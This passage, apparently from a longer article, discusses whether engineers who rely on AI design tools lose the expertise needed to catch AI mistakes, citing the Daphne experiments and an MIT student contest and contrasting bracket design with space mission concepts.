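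The Daphne experiments tested learning after a single short task, so they could not detect whether an engineer had lost a skill built up over years. The MIT contest shows why such a loss would matter. Andreea Bobu, one of the professors who ran it, concluded that students needed enough expertise to catch the AI's mistakes and enough curiosity to use it where it could help. But the contest compared students who had already learned more with those who had learned less, and did not test whether using AI had made anyone's judgement worse.

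The danger is probably greater for missions than for brackets. A vibration test may break a weak bracket even if its designer thought it was sound, but a mission concept can't be physically tested in this way. Its scores come from a model of cost and scientific value, and engineers have to justify it to the people who will pay for it and use its data. The engineers need to know the alternatives well enough to notice when a concept has scored well for the wrong reasons.
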